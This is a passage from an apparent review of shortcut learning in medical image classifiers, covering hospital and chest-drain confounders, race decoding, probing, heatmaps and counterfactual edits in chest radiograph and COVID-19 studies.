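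A network can use the hospital as a clue only if the hospital can be identified from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (96%).

Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable radiographs came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted brightness, so that air appeared white. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, by looking through the images. Among patients with portable radiographs, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. So a network trained and tested at a single hospital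 can also learn a shortcut from the equipment, and the shortcut would raise its score on an internal test.

The study also includes heatmaps for the network that recognises hospitals. The published examples highlight the metal laterality marker in the corner of the image, so they are easy to misread as showing that covering the marker would fix the problem.

The researchers' own calculation makes that remedy doubtful. They used class activation maps with 7 × 7 cells and calculated how strongly each cell, taken alone, indicated that a radiograph came from the NIH. In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. A plain map of this evidence would have been coloured over most of the chest, so the marker would not have stood out.

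To make the marker visible, the researchers subtracted the map's mean from every cell. The resulting map shows only which cells had more evidence than the average cell in the same image. The marker was the strongest clue, but the subtraction hid the many others. Zech and colleagues suspect that some of those clues come from the way each hospital acquires, processes or compresses its images.

The figure of 35.7 may overstate how widely the clues were spread. A cell in the last layer also draws on pixels outside its own block, so some cells over the lungs may have responded to the marker. Covering the marker and running the network again would have tested this.

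### Adding a second hospital to the training data

Developers often hope that more varied training data will make a network more reliable. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections: the NIH images, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They trained a network on images from one hospital and tested it on images from that hospital and a second one. Then they added images from the second hospital to the training set and tested again. Each time, they measured accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four values.

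Adding the second hospital lowered this worst accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (about 43%), even though the test included that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

They again attribute this to prevalence. In the Stanford data, 9.25% of images have a pneumothorax label, compared with only 0.31% in PadChest. A network trained on both can lower its loss by raising the score of any image that looks like a Stanford film. It then correctly classifies more of Stanford's diseased patients and PadChest's healthy patients, but misclassifies more of Stanford's healthy patients and PadChest's diseased patients. The changes followed this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons with a lower worst accuracy. Better recognition of the disease itself should not have made the network less accurate for two of these four groups.

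Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to recognise. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on signs of which hospital an image came from when the disease is easy to see. They also tried discarding images until the disease was equally common in the images from both hospitals. This often helped, but in some cases the balanced network did worse than one trained on images from a single hospital. Balancing removes the link between hospital and disease, but leaves fewer images to learn from.

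### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain shortcut by comparing patients within one collection. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network that Zech had trained on NIH images and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one and 0.87 overall.

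These numbers are not quite consistent. With drains in 80% of the cases, the weighted average of the two AUCs is 0.91, if the researchers compared both groups with the same healthy images. Non-experts who later labeled images in the official NIH test set found drains in 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images, or 63%, which would give an average of 0.88. The two test sets may not be identical, so this isn't conclusive, but the true share of cases with drains may well be below 80%.

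The paper also reports that a positive prediction was right 90% of the time for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems. If the researchers counted the same false alarms against both groups, the larger group would have the higher figure even if the network were equally sensitive to both. A group with four times as many cases would score 86% instead of 60% for that reason alone. Group size does not inflate the AUC in this way.

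An auditor has to notice a pattern before anyone can measure it, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal values, without using the drain labels, and compared the groups with the most and the fewest errors. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with the most errors and 84% in the group with the fewest. The same method found little in a collection of bone radiographs, where metal implants were almost equally common in both groups.

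A lower AUC on cases without drains does not prove that the network uses the drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the cases without drains may be harder to see. A similar gap can arise without any treatment device. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Images with a drain but no pneumothorax are more informative, because they contain no air whose visibility could raise their scores. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in both datasets, for both sexes, and whether or not the image had a pneumothorax label. Some images labelled negative may have contained a little air, but this result still supports the shortcut explanation much better than the difference in AUC does.

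### Repetitions and exceptions

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison on Stanford images, using three test sets that each had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. For networks trained on 24,000 images, the AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. For networks trained on 4,000 images, the AUCs were lower and the gap between all and none was 10 points instead of 8, so the larger training set did not remove the problem.

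None of the healthy images in these test sets had a drain, so the drain was a perfect clue in the set where every pneumothorax case had one. In practice, some patients have a drain but no pneumothorax. A network that relied on the drain would wrongly flag these patients, but these test sets could not show that error.

The same gap appears in models that learn from radiology reports instead of fixed labels. CLIP-based models turn images and text into lists of numbers, and their training brings each image close to the text of its own report. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them. To detect a disease, they compared each radiograph with two short phrases, one naming the disease and one stating that there were no findings. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, A, adjusted for the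 share r of positive images:

adjusted area = 1 − log(A)/log(r)

A value of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On NIH images, five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains than without. CXR-CLIP was the exception, although the paper's abstract reports the gap for all six. The model could hardly have shown a meaningful gap, since its AUC for pneumothorax on Boston images was 0.45, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

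Sourget and colleagues also compared the models' performance by patients' age, sex and race on the Boston images. It differed most between age groups, and less between men and women or between most racial groups. There were too few positive cases among Asian patients and among patients aged 18 to 25 for a reliable estimate. A difference between age groups is by itself weak evidence of shortcuts, because older patients often have several diseases at once, which can make a radiograph harder to interpret.

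One of the six models, MedCLIP, later appeared to have a much smaller problem with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal values at several depths. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on NIH images with drains and 0.812 on images without them.

Pedersen and colleagues made a different comparison, because they also divided the images without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Within the drain group, the drain cannot help a network distinguish images with pneumothorax from those without, because all of them have one. A network could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap in this test.

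The drain labels are a further weakness. People had labelled the pneumothorax cases, but for the other images both teams used the output of a network that detects drains. The network found drains in 46% of the NIH test images without pneumothorax, which seems high. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five unusual images and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* keeps only the Stanford images with the highest and lowest drain scores. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the drains that are hardest to see.

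Not every network has large gaps between groups. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to detect up to 124 findings. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up dangerous pressure. They counted an AUC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and performance was not meaningfully worse in any subgroup they examined. Large subgroup failures are therefore avoidable, but similar AUCs across groups do not show which features the network used.

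### Matching patients by their earlier risk

Besides checking for shortcuts they already suspect, such as drains and hospitals, researchers can ask whether a network recognises the disease or only the kind of patient who tends to have it. To study this, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, trained classifiers on discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays of patients in the Boston collection. Without any image, the classifiers predicted the pneumothorax label of a later radiograph with an AUC of 0.712.

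The researchers then paired each patient who had a finding with one who did not but had nearly the same predicted risk. In this matched set, guessing a patient's history from the radiograph no longer helped. The image network's AUC fell significantly for all 13 labels, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

One explanation is that the network had been using signs of the patient's general condition. Another is that the matched patients without the finding were unusually hard to classify. Matching keeps nearly all the positive cases and selects negative cases that resemble them, so it removes many healthy people whose films are easy to classify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

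They also kept every patient but weighted them so that earlier risk no longer predicted the label. The AUC again fell for every label, but by less, and the drop was significant for only six of the 13. This suggests that the harder comparison group accounts for part of the drop in the matched set.

### Why scores change at a new hospital

The same difficulty affects comparisons between hospitals, where both the patients and the labels change. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network on NIH images and tested it at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Its mean AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, on the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels share. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, on the ten findings that could be compared. Their vision transformer's mean AUC also fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi.

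The networks were probably no better at recognising disease in Vietnam than at the hospital where they were trained. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the labels explain the higher AUC in Hanoi. Software extracted the NIH labels from reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, so label errors cause fewer correct predictions to be counted as wrong in the Hanoi test. Differences between the patients may also have contributed. All the Hanoi images are standard back-to-front views of adults, whereas most of the Stanford images with a recorded view are front-to-back, the usual view for patients who cannot stand. A higher or lower external AUC doesn't establish whether a network uses shortcuts. The thresholds the researchers set at the NIH transferred much less well than the networks' ranking of images did.

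*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition for chest radiograph networks, similarly cautions against attributing the difference between internal and external test scores to the hospital alone. One task used Spanish images for the internal test and NIH images for the external one. The external test had only 79 images, 28 of which showed scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Networks were scored by average precision, which changes with the prevalence of each finding.

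A shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as the chest drain, may cause no drop in performance, as Zech and colleagues also warned. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that research on COVID-19 detection also found that testing on external data is not enough to show that a network is reliable.

When they tested their Stanford networks on NIH images, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.81 for cases with drains and from 0.77 to 0.66 for cases without drains. A developer whose external test set consisted mostly of treated patients would have seen only a small decline and might have concluded that the network was ready for use, although it had become much worse at finding the patients who still needed a drain.

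## Information other than disease that networks read from images

Decoding studies test whether images contain information other than disease, such as the scanner or the patient's sex. The simplest design trains a network as usual but replaces the disease label with another variable, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospital. If the network succeeds on new images, the images contain the information. Other studies freeze the weights of a trained disease network, so that further training cannot change them. They then fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the values the network computes internally, usually the averages f₁, f₂ and so on that feed the disease score. If the probe succeeds, the information is still present in those values.

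Most of the disagreement in this literature is about how to establish whether the disease score depends on that information.

### Scanners, falls and broken hips

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tried to predict 20 variables from hip radiographs taken at Mount Sinai. One was fracture, and five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the case, including the scanner, the technician, the radiation dose and the time a radiologist took to interpret the image. The training set had 17,587 images and the test set 5,970.

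The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. They predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority about as well as they predicted fracture, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78. The AUC was 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer and 1.00 for the scanner model, though the latter task only required telling apart the two most common of 12 scanners.

Most of these variables were also linked to fracture. The hospital variables known at the time of the scan predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

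To test whether the fracture model depended on such variables, the researchers changed the test set. They paired each of its 207 fracture images with a fracture-free image from a patient as similar as possible on the chosen variables.

| Variables used for matching | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

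With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). A developer who had balanced only age and sex would have missed the problem. The patient variables may not be the only cause of the drop to 0.67, because matching on pain and falls also happened to equalise fracture risk on the two most used scanners.

Matching can make a test harder, as in Wang and colleagues' study of discharge summaries, but a model that detected the broken bone should have stayed above chance. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture network from the University of Adelaide, and the network's AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched patients, although they had fewer variables to match on.

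The design of the Mount Sinai model probably explains much of the difference. Its kernels came from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers did not retrain them on radiographs. They shrank each radiograph to 299 × 299 pixels, took 2,048 averaged features from the network, and compressed these to 10 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images differ most. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fracture line covers few pixels and adds little to the differences between images, so the compression may well have discarded it. Only 572 training images showed a fracture. The Adelaide network first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and it had twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures. The Mount Sinai study therefore proves that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78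 without detecting the disease, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

Hidden use of patient variables also creates a problem for a doctor who already knows them. A doctor who treats the score as independent evidence multiplies two terms:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio of the score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of patients have a fracture and that a recent fall multiplies the odds by 4. A patient who recently fell would have a risk of 11%. If the network's score also multiplies the odds by 4, but only because the network has recognised the kind of patient who falls, a doctor who combines the score with the fall counts the fall twice and arrives at 33%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this error by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model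 trained on both together.

### Self-reported race

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. This was less expected than finding traces of age or of the scanner in a radiograph. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used chest radiographs from Boston, Stanford and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, with more than 220,000 images in each collection. The AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 at the training hospital and 0.91 to 0.98 at the other two. Networks that distinguished only Black from White patients reached 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

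The researchers tested several explanations by predicting race from other variables without the image. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, the disease labels at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The image network still reached an AUC of 0.96 for Black patients in Boston after the researchers darkened the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. However, the AUC was only 0.75 after training on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases, perhaps partly because balancing left fewer training images.

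Next they looked for the part of the image that contained the signal. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blur was severe, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks did better than chance even with images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels.

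The preprint of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, has the most detailed results by location. The researchers divided the Boston radiographs into nine equal patches. When they blanked out any one patch and trained a network on the rest, the AUC for identifying White patients was 0.90 or 0.91. Then they trained networks on one patch alone:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
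|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

According to the published paper, one ninth of the image is almost as good as the whole in most cases. That fits the top row but overstates the results for the other two. A laterality marker in one corner can't explain these numbers.

Each of these networks was trained on altered images, so the experiments show where information about race is available, not which part of it the original network used. A more direct test of what the original network used is to cover the regions that Grad-CAM marked and run that network again. The race AUC fell, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher in the published version and above 0.86 in the preprint. This discrepancy leaves the size of the drop uncertain, but in both versions much of the signal lay outside the highlighted regions.

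Differences in how hospitals acquire images could explain part of the signal. Banerjee and colleagues list scanner settings and technicians' habits as possible sources, but consider them insufficient to explain it. Gichoya and colleagues found that models still predicted race well when all training images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. Differences between machines are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although staff can use different settings on the same machine for different patients.

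*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately at several institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks had inferred race from other variables that differ between racial groups. The result for chest radiographs may therefore not extend to every kind of scan.

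### Why a heatmap misses a diffuse signal

A signal spread over the whole image can dominate a network's score and still be invisible on the heatmap, because the score depends on the sum of all the cells in the class activation map. Suppose a pneumonia network has a 7 × 7 map, and a patch of diseased lung gives one cell the value 6 and the others 0. The scanner also leaves a faint noise pattern everywhere, which the network has learned to associate with pneumonia, and which adds 0.2 to every cell. The noise adds 9.8 to the total, more than the 6 from the diseased lung, but the heatmap highlights only the diseased patch.

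The noise contributes 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 to the total and the disease contributes 6, so 62% of the evidence comes from the scanner. But the lung cell now has the value 6.2 and every other cell has 0.2, about 3% of the maximum. After rescaling, the heatmap has one bright spot on the diseased lung and almost no colour elsewhere, which a radiologist would see as perfect localisation.

Covering one region at a time would not reveal the scanner either, because each cell outside the lung contributes only about 1% of the total. Testing for a diffuse cue requires changing it across the whole image.

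### Encoded and used

Banerjee and colleagues also trained a network to detect disease in the Boston radiographs, without training it on race. They then froze its weights and replaced its last layer with a probe for race. The probe had an AUC of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that networks trained to detect disease are likely to learn cues related to race and to "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

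Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected to the second half of that conclusion. The last layer of a network determines which of the values it receives affect the score. A probe has its own last layer, with different weights, so it can extract information that the disease layer does not use.

In a hypothetical example, a network computes two features, f₁ and f₂, for each patient. Its disease score is f₁ + f₂, and a probe for the patient's group computes f₁ − f₂.

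| Patient | f₁ | f₂ | Disease score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Group B, ill | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Group A, healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B, healthy | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The probe identifies every patient's group, yet equally ill patients get the same disease score in both groups. If the disease score were 2f₁ + f₂ instead, the four scores would be 8, 7, 2 and 1, and patients in group A would score one point higher than equally ill patients in group B. The probe's result would not change. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe fails, the last layer cannot be using the information, but if it succeeds, the last layer may or may not be using it.

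They then showed how little a successful probe may mean. They fitted probes for race to four frozen networks with the same architecture and applied them to Stanford radiographs:

| Frozen network | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
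| Random weights, no training | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed a radiograph, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. Yet a probe could predict race from its features about as well as from those of the disease networks. Training on disease therefore added almost nothing to what a probe could extract, and any claim based on a probe needs a comparison with an untrained or unrelated network.

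Glocker and colleagues also looked for positive evidence that the networks used race to detect disease. They trained a network on disease, sex and race together, and its AUCs for disease were about the same as those of the network trained on disease alone. In plots of the internal values, the direction that separated diseased from healthy patients did not separate racial groups or the sexes. But for pleural effusion, the scores of Black patients were somewhat shifted, and the network detected effusions less well in these patients, even after the researchers balanced the test set for age and prevalence. They found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but acknowledged that their plots could miss a weak link and that errors in the labels could also cause such differences.

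### The case for still worrying about encoding

Later studies also used probes, but tried to connect the results to harm. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) repeated the frozen-network test on four chest radiograph tasks and on images of the eye and the skin. The probes found substantial information about age, sex and race in all of them, and the study treats this encoding as a cause of unequal performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) offers a way to test that claim. It measures how strongly a network encodes an attribute and how unfair its predictions are, then checks whether the two are correlated, because a correlation is better evidence of a shortcut than a successful probe alone.

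In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a probe on a chest radiograph network predicted age, sex and race from 480 images better than three experienced radiologists did. Gichoya and colleagues worry about this gap because a radiologist who cannot recognise race in an image cannot notice that a network is using it. Their concern is a good reason to measure performance by group, but it doesn't show that any particular network uses race.

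### Removing the information

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how much linear classifiers use a patient characteristic by removing it from their input. They ran the Boston radiographs through six frozen networks that had not trained on them, and took each network's final list of internal values for each image. From each value they subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic. They then trained a new linear classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how far its AUC fell.

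In the four-patient example, this amounts to subtracting each group's average. The averages of f₁ and f₂ are 2 and 1 in group A, and 1 and 2 in group B. After the subtraction, both ill patients have the values (1, 1) and both healthy patients have (−1, −1). The probe gives 0 for everyone, while f₁ + f₂ still separates the ill from the healthy.

Across 24 patient attributes, how well a probe could decode an attribute was a poor guide to how much its removal mattered:

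| Attribute | Probe AUC | Mean drop in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of the statistical link between an attribute and a finding predicted the drop much better, explaining about half of its variation. The choice of network made no detectable difference. This supports Glocker's distinction, but also gives some support to concerns about encoding. Because the networks already encode the attribute, one that hardly matters at one hospital could matter at another where it is more closely associated with the disease. Kim and colleagues could not test this because they had linked diagnoses for only one hospital.

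The drop for heart failure is not evidence of a shortcut, because removing the trace of heart failure probably removes real signs of disease as well. Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart and fluid in and around the lungs, which are among the findings the classifiers had to detect.

The small drops for sex and race are limited evidence too. The subtraction removes only the information that a linear formula can extract, and a small neural network could still decode sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 afterwards. The researchers also retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could compensate with the remaining features. A small drop therefore shows that a classifier did not need the attribute, but not that the original classifier ignored it. These networks also stayed frozen, whereas developers often retrain the whole network for a new task.

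Removing race did not make performance more equal. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC averaged 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings are and how they appear in each group. Some of the gap is also estimation error, because the four groups' estimated AUCs would differ even if the true values were equal. Unequal performance, like a successful probe, therefore does not prove that a network uses race.

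### At what depth a shortcut appears

Researchers can also place probes in the earlier layers to follow how a prediction develops. According to Pedersen and colleagues, who adopted the method, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh trained convolutional networks on images with artificial shortcuts. Noise spread over the whole image affected the probes in early layers, and a small red square affected those in later layers. This is plausible, because noise can be recognised in any small patch, while an object can be recognised only once later layers combine its edges.

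Pedersen and colleagues applied the method to MedCLIP. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image network and trained each to predict disease. The final probe did only slightly better on images with chest drains than on those without. They also measured each probe's confidence, defined as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. On NIH images, confidence stayed low up to the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without. In the latter group, confidence was higher for patients with a drain.

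The researchers interpret the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut, as with the red square. But confidence rose for patients with a pneumothorax whether or not they had a drain, and the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local feature. The difference among patients without a pneumothorax is more relevant. However, a probe could be confidently right or confidently wrong about these patients, and only confident errors would suggest reliance on the drain. The researchers also found, on inspection, that the drain labels for these patients are unreliable.

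Glocker's objection also applies to the probes. Pedersen and colleagues trained them on new labels, so the curves show how well a classifier can predict those labels from MedCLIP's internal values, but not what information MedCLIP uses when it matches an image to a text.

The researchers repeated the test on Spanish radiographs from two makes of scanner. For pneumothorax, confidence rose as early as the third block, which would fit a diffuse trace of the scanner. However, only four test images from one of the scanners showed a pneumothorax, and that scanner's images also have an "R" in the corner, which is a localised cue. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the curves which kind of shortcut is present.

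## Altering or removing parts of the image

Neither a probe nor a heatmap establishes which feature changed a network's score. To find that out, a researcher can change one feature of the image, leave the rest alone and run the same network again. If z is the raw score, the effect of the edit is

Δ = z(edited image) − z(original image)

A single value of Δ is hard to interpret, because almost any edit moves the score a little. A letter pasted into a radiograph has sharp edges, and the network may respond to sharp edges anywhere. The researcher therefore also makes control edits, for example by pasting in other patches of the same size. If r of n control edits have a larger effect than the edit under study, the p-value is

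p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

The raw score is in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has the disease. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and each one-point increase multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

### Two COVID-19 datasets

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal publication 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks were using. The earlier groups had typically taken positive images from one source and negative images from another. On such data, a model that recognises only the source ranks every positive image above every negative one, which gives it an AUC of 1.

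The researchers first rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH and positive images from an online repository of 408 radiographs, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. They then assembled a second dataset that they expected to be fairer. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same regional system, though from a different period.

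They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues reported these AUCs:

| Training data | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online repository | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The paper describes the first drop as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. The network's AUC fell from 0.492 above that level to 0.26 above it. By the same measure, the network trained on the Valencia images lost 60% of its performance, so taking both groups of patients from one region had not solved the problem.

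The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop. Complex networks may be more prone to shortcuts, so they tried a simpler network and a logistic regression on fixed features. The two datasets defined the disease differently. Images in scientific papers probably show clear cases, whereas a Valencia patient counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. So they repeated the test, counting only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop persisted each time.

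### Candidates from heatmaps and generated images

To find out which shortcuts the networks had learned, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with expected gradients, using negative training images as the comparison set. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted places where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19: laterality markers, the borders of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or arrows that appeared only in images from the online repository. For one positive patient, the strongest colour was in the bottom corners of the film, and for another, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

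The researchers got a second list of candidates from a generative adversarial network, a type of model that learns to produce realistic images. Their version, CycleGAN, has two generators. Generator G turns a negative radiograph into one that looks positive, and generator F does the reverse. Two other networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to make that difficult. Training also penalises the generators when a round trip fails to restore the original:

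L = mean |F(G(x)) − x| + mean |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a negative image and y is a positive one. Without this penalty, G could produce a convincing positive radiograph of a different person's chest. The penalty should make the generated image resemble the original except in the features that distinguish the two groups. Such an altered image, which shows what would change the prediction, is called a counterfactual.

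The generator made both lungs more opaque, as the disease does, to make a patient look positive, and made them clearer to make a patient look negative. It also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders.

The generators learned from the two groups of images, not from the COVID-19 classifiers, so the classifiers could have ignored some of these differences. To check, DeGrave and colleagues ran the generated images through the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The researchers concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. This is plausible, but the lungs, markers and borders changed together, so finding out how much each contributed would require editing one feature at a time.

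### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

The researchers swapped the laterality markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. In a separate edit, they moved the shoulders in a negative radiograph to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the positive images. The probabilities below are calculated from the reported log odds.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
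|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative patient's marker on the positive image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Positive patient's marker on the negative image | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For each edit, they made 1,000 control edits with random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did (p = 0.001). In each of the other two cases, four of the 1,000 patches raised the score more than the edit under study did (p = 0.005).

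One marker therefore moved the network's prediction from near certainty that a patient did not have COVID-19 to a probability of about 50%. But the other two predictions did not flip. The positive image kept a probability of 98.8% after its marker was removed, so other features of that image also supported the prediction, perhaps in the lungs, at the borders or both.

These figures come from single examples. The 1,000 control patches show that the marker mattered more than other parts of the same images, but not whether this holds for other patients. Estimating how much markers matter in general would require an average over many pairs.

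### External tests and the case for explanations

DeGrave and colleagues drew two broad conclusions. The first, which agrees with Zech and colleagues' warning, is that external tests alone are not enough, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. To support this, they showed that networks could distinguish men from women, and front-to-back from back-to-front views, with AUCs of at least 0.949 on external images.

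Such a shortcut requires a feature that the network can recognise at both hospitals and that is linked to the disease in the same direction at both. In the Valencia dataset, 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones were front-to-back views. By the formula for ranking patients by hospital, the view alone gives an AUC of (0.581 + 0.953)/2 = 0.77 there. In the other dataset, front-to-back views made up 26% of the positive images, which came from the online repository, and 40% of the negative ones, which came from the NIH. A network that had learned in Valencia to associate this view with COVID-19 would get an AUC of about 0.43 using the view alone on this dataset, which is worse than guessing. The position of the shoulders is a better example, because it differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets.

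The researchers also estimated that less than half of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They reasoned that half the performance disappeared at the new site and that shortcuts probably explained part of the rest. They attributed the whole drop to shortcuts, which is reasonable given their checks, but they did not measure how much of it shortcuts caused.

Their second conclusion is that developers should have to apply explanation methods before a network enters clinical use. The study's heatmaps were useful because they drew attention to the markers and the shoulders, but the evidence that the network used those features came from the edits. Requiring only heatmaps would therefore not be enough, particularly for diffuse cues such as scanner noise.

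### Radiographs without lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) removed the lungs altogether. They scaled each radiograph so that its shorter side had 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square of 300 × 300 pixels, up to 69% of the image. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to recognise which of four collections an image came from: the NIH images, the Stanford images, a set of children's radiographs, or an earlier, 144-image version of the online COVID-19 repository.

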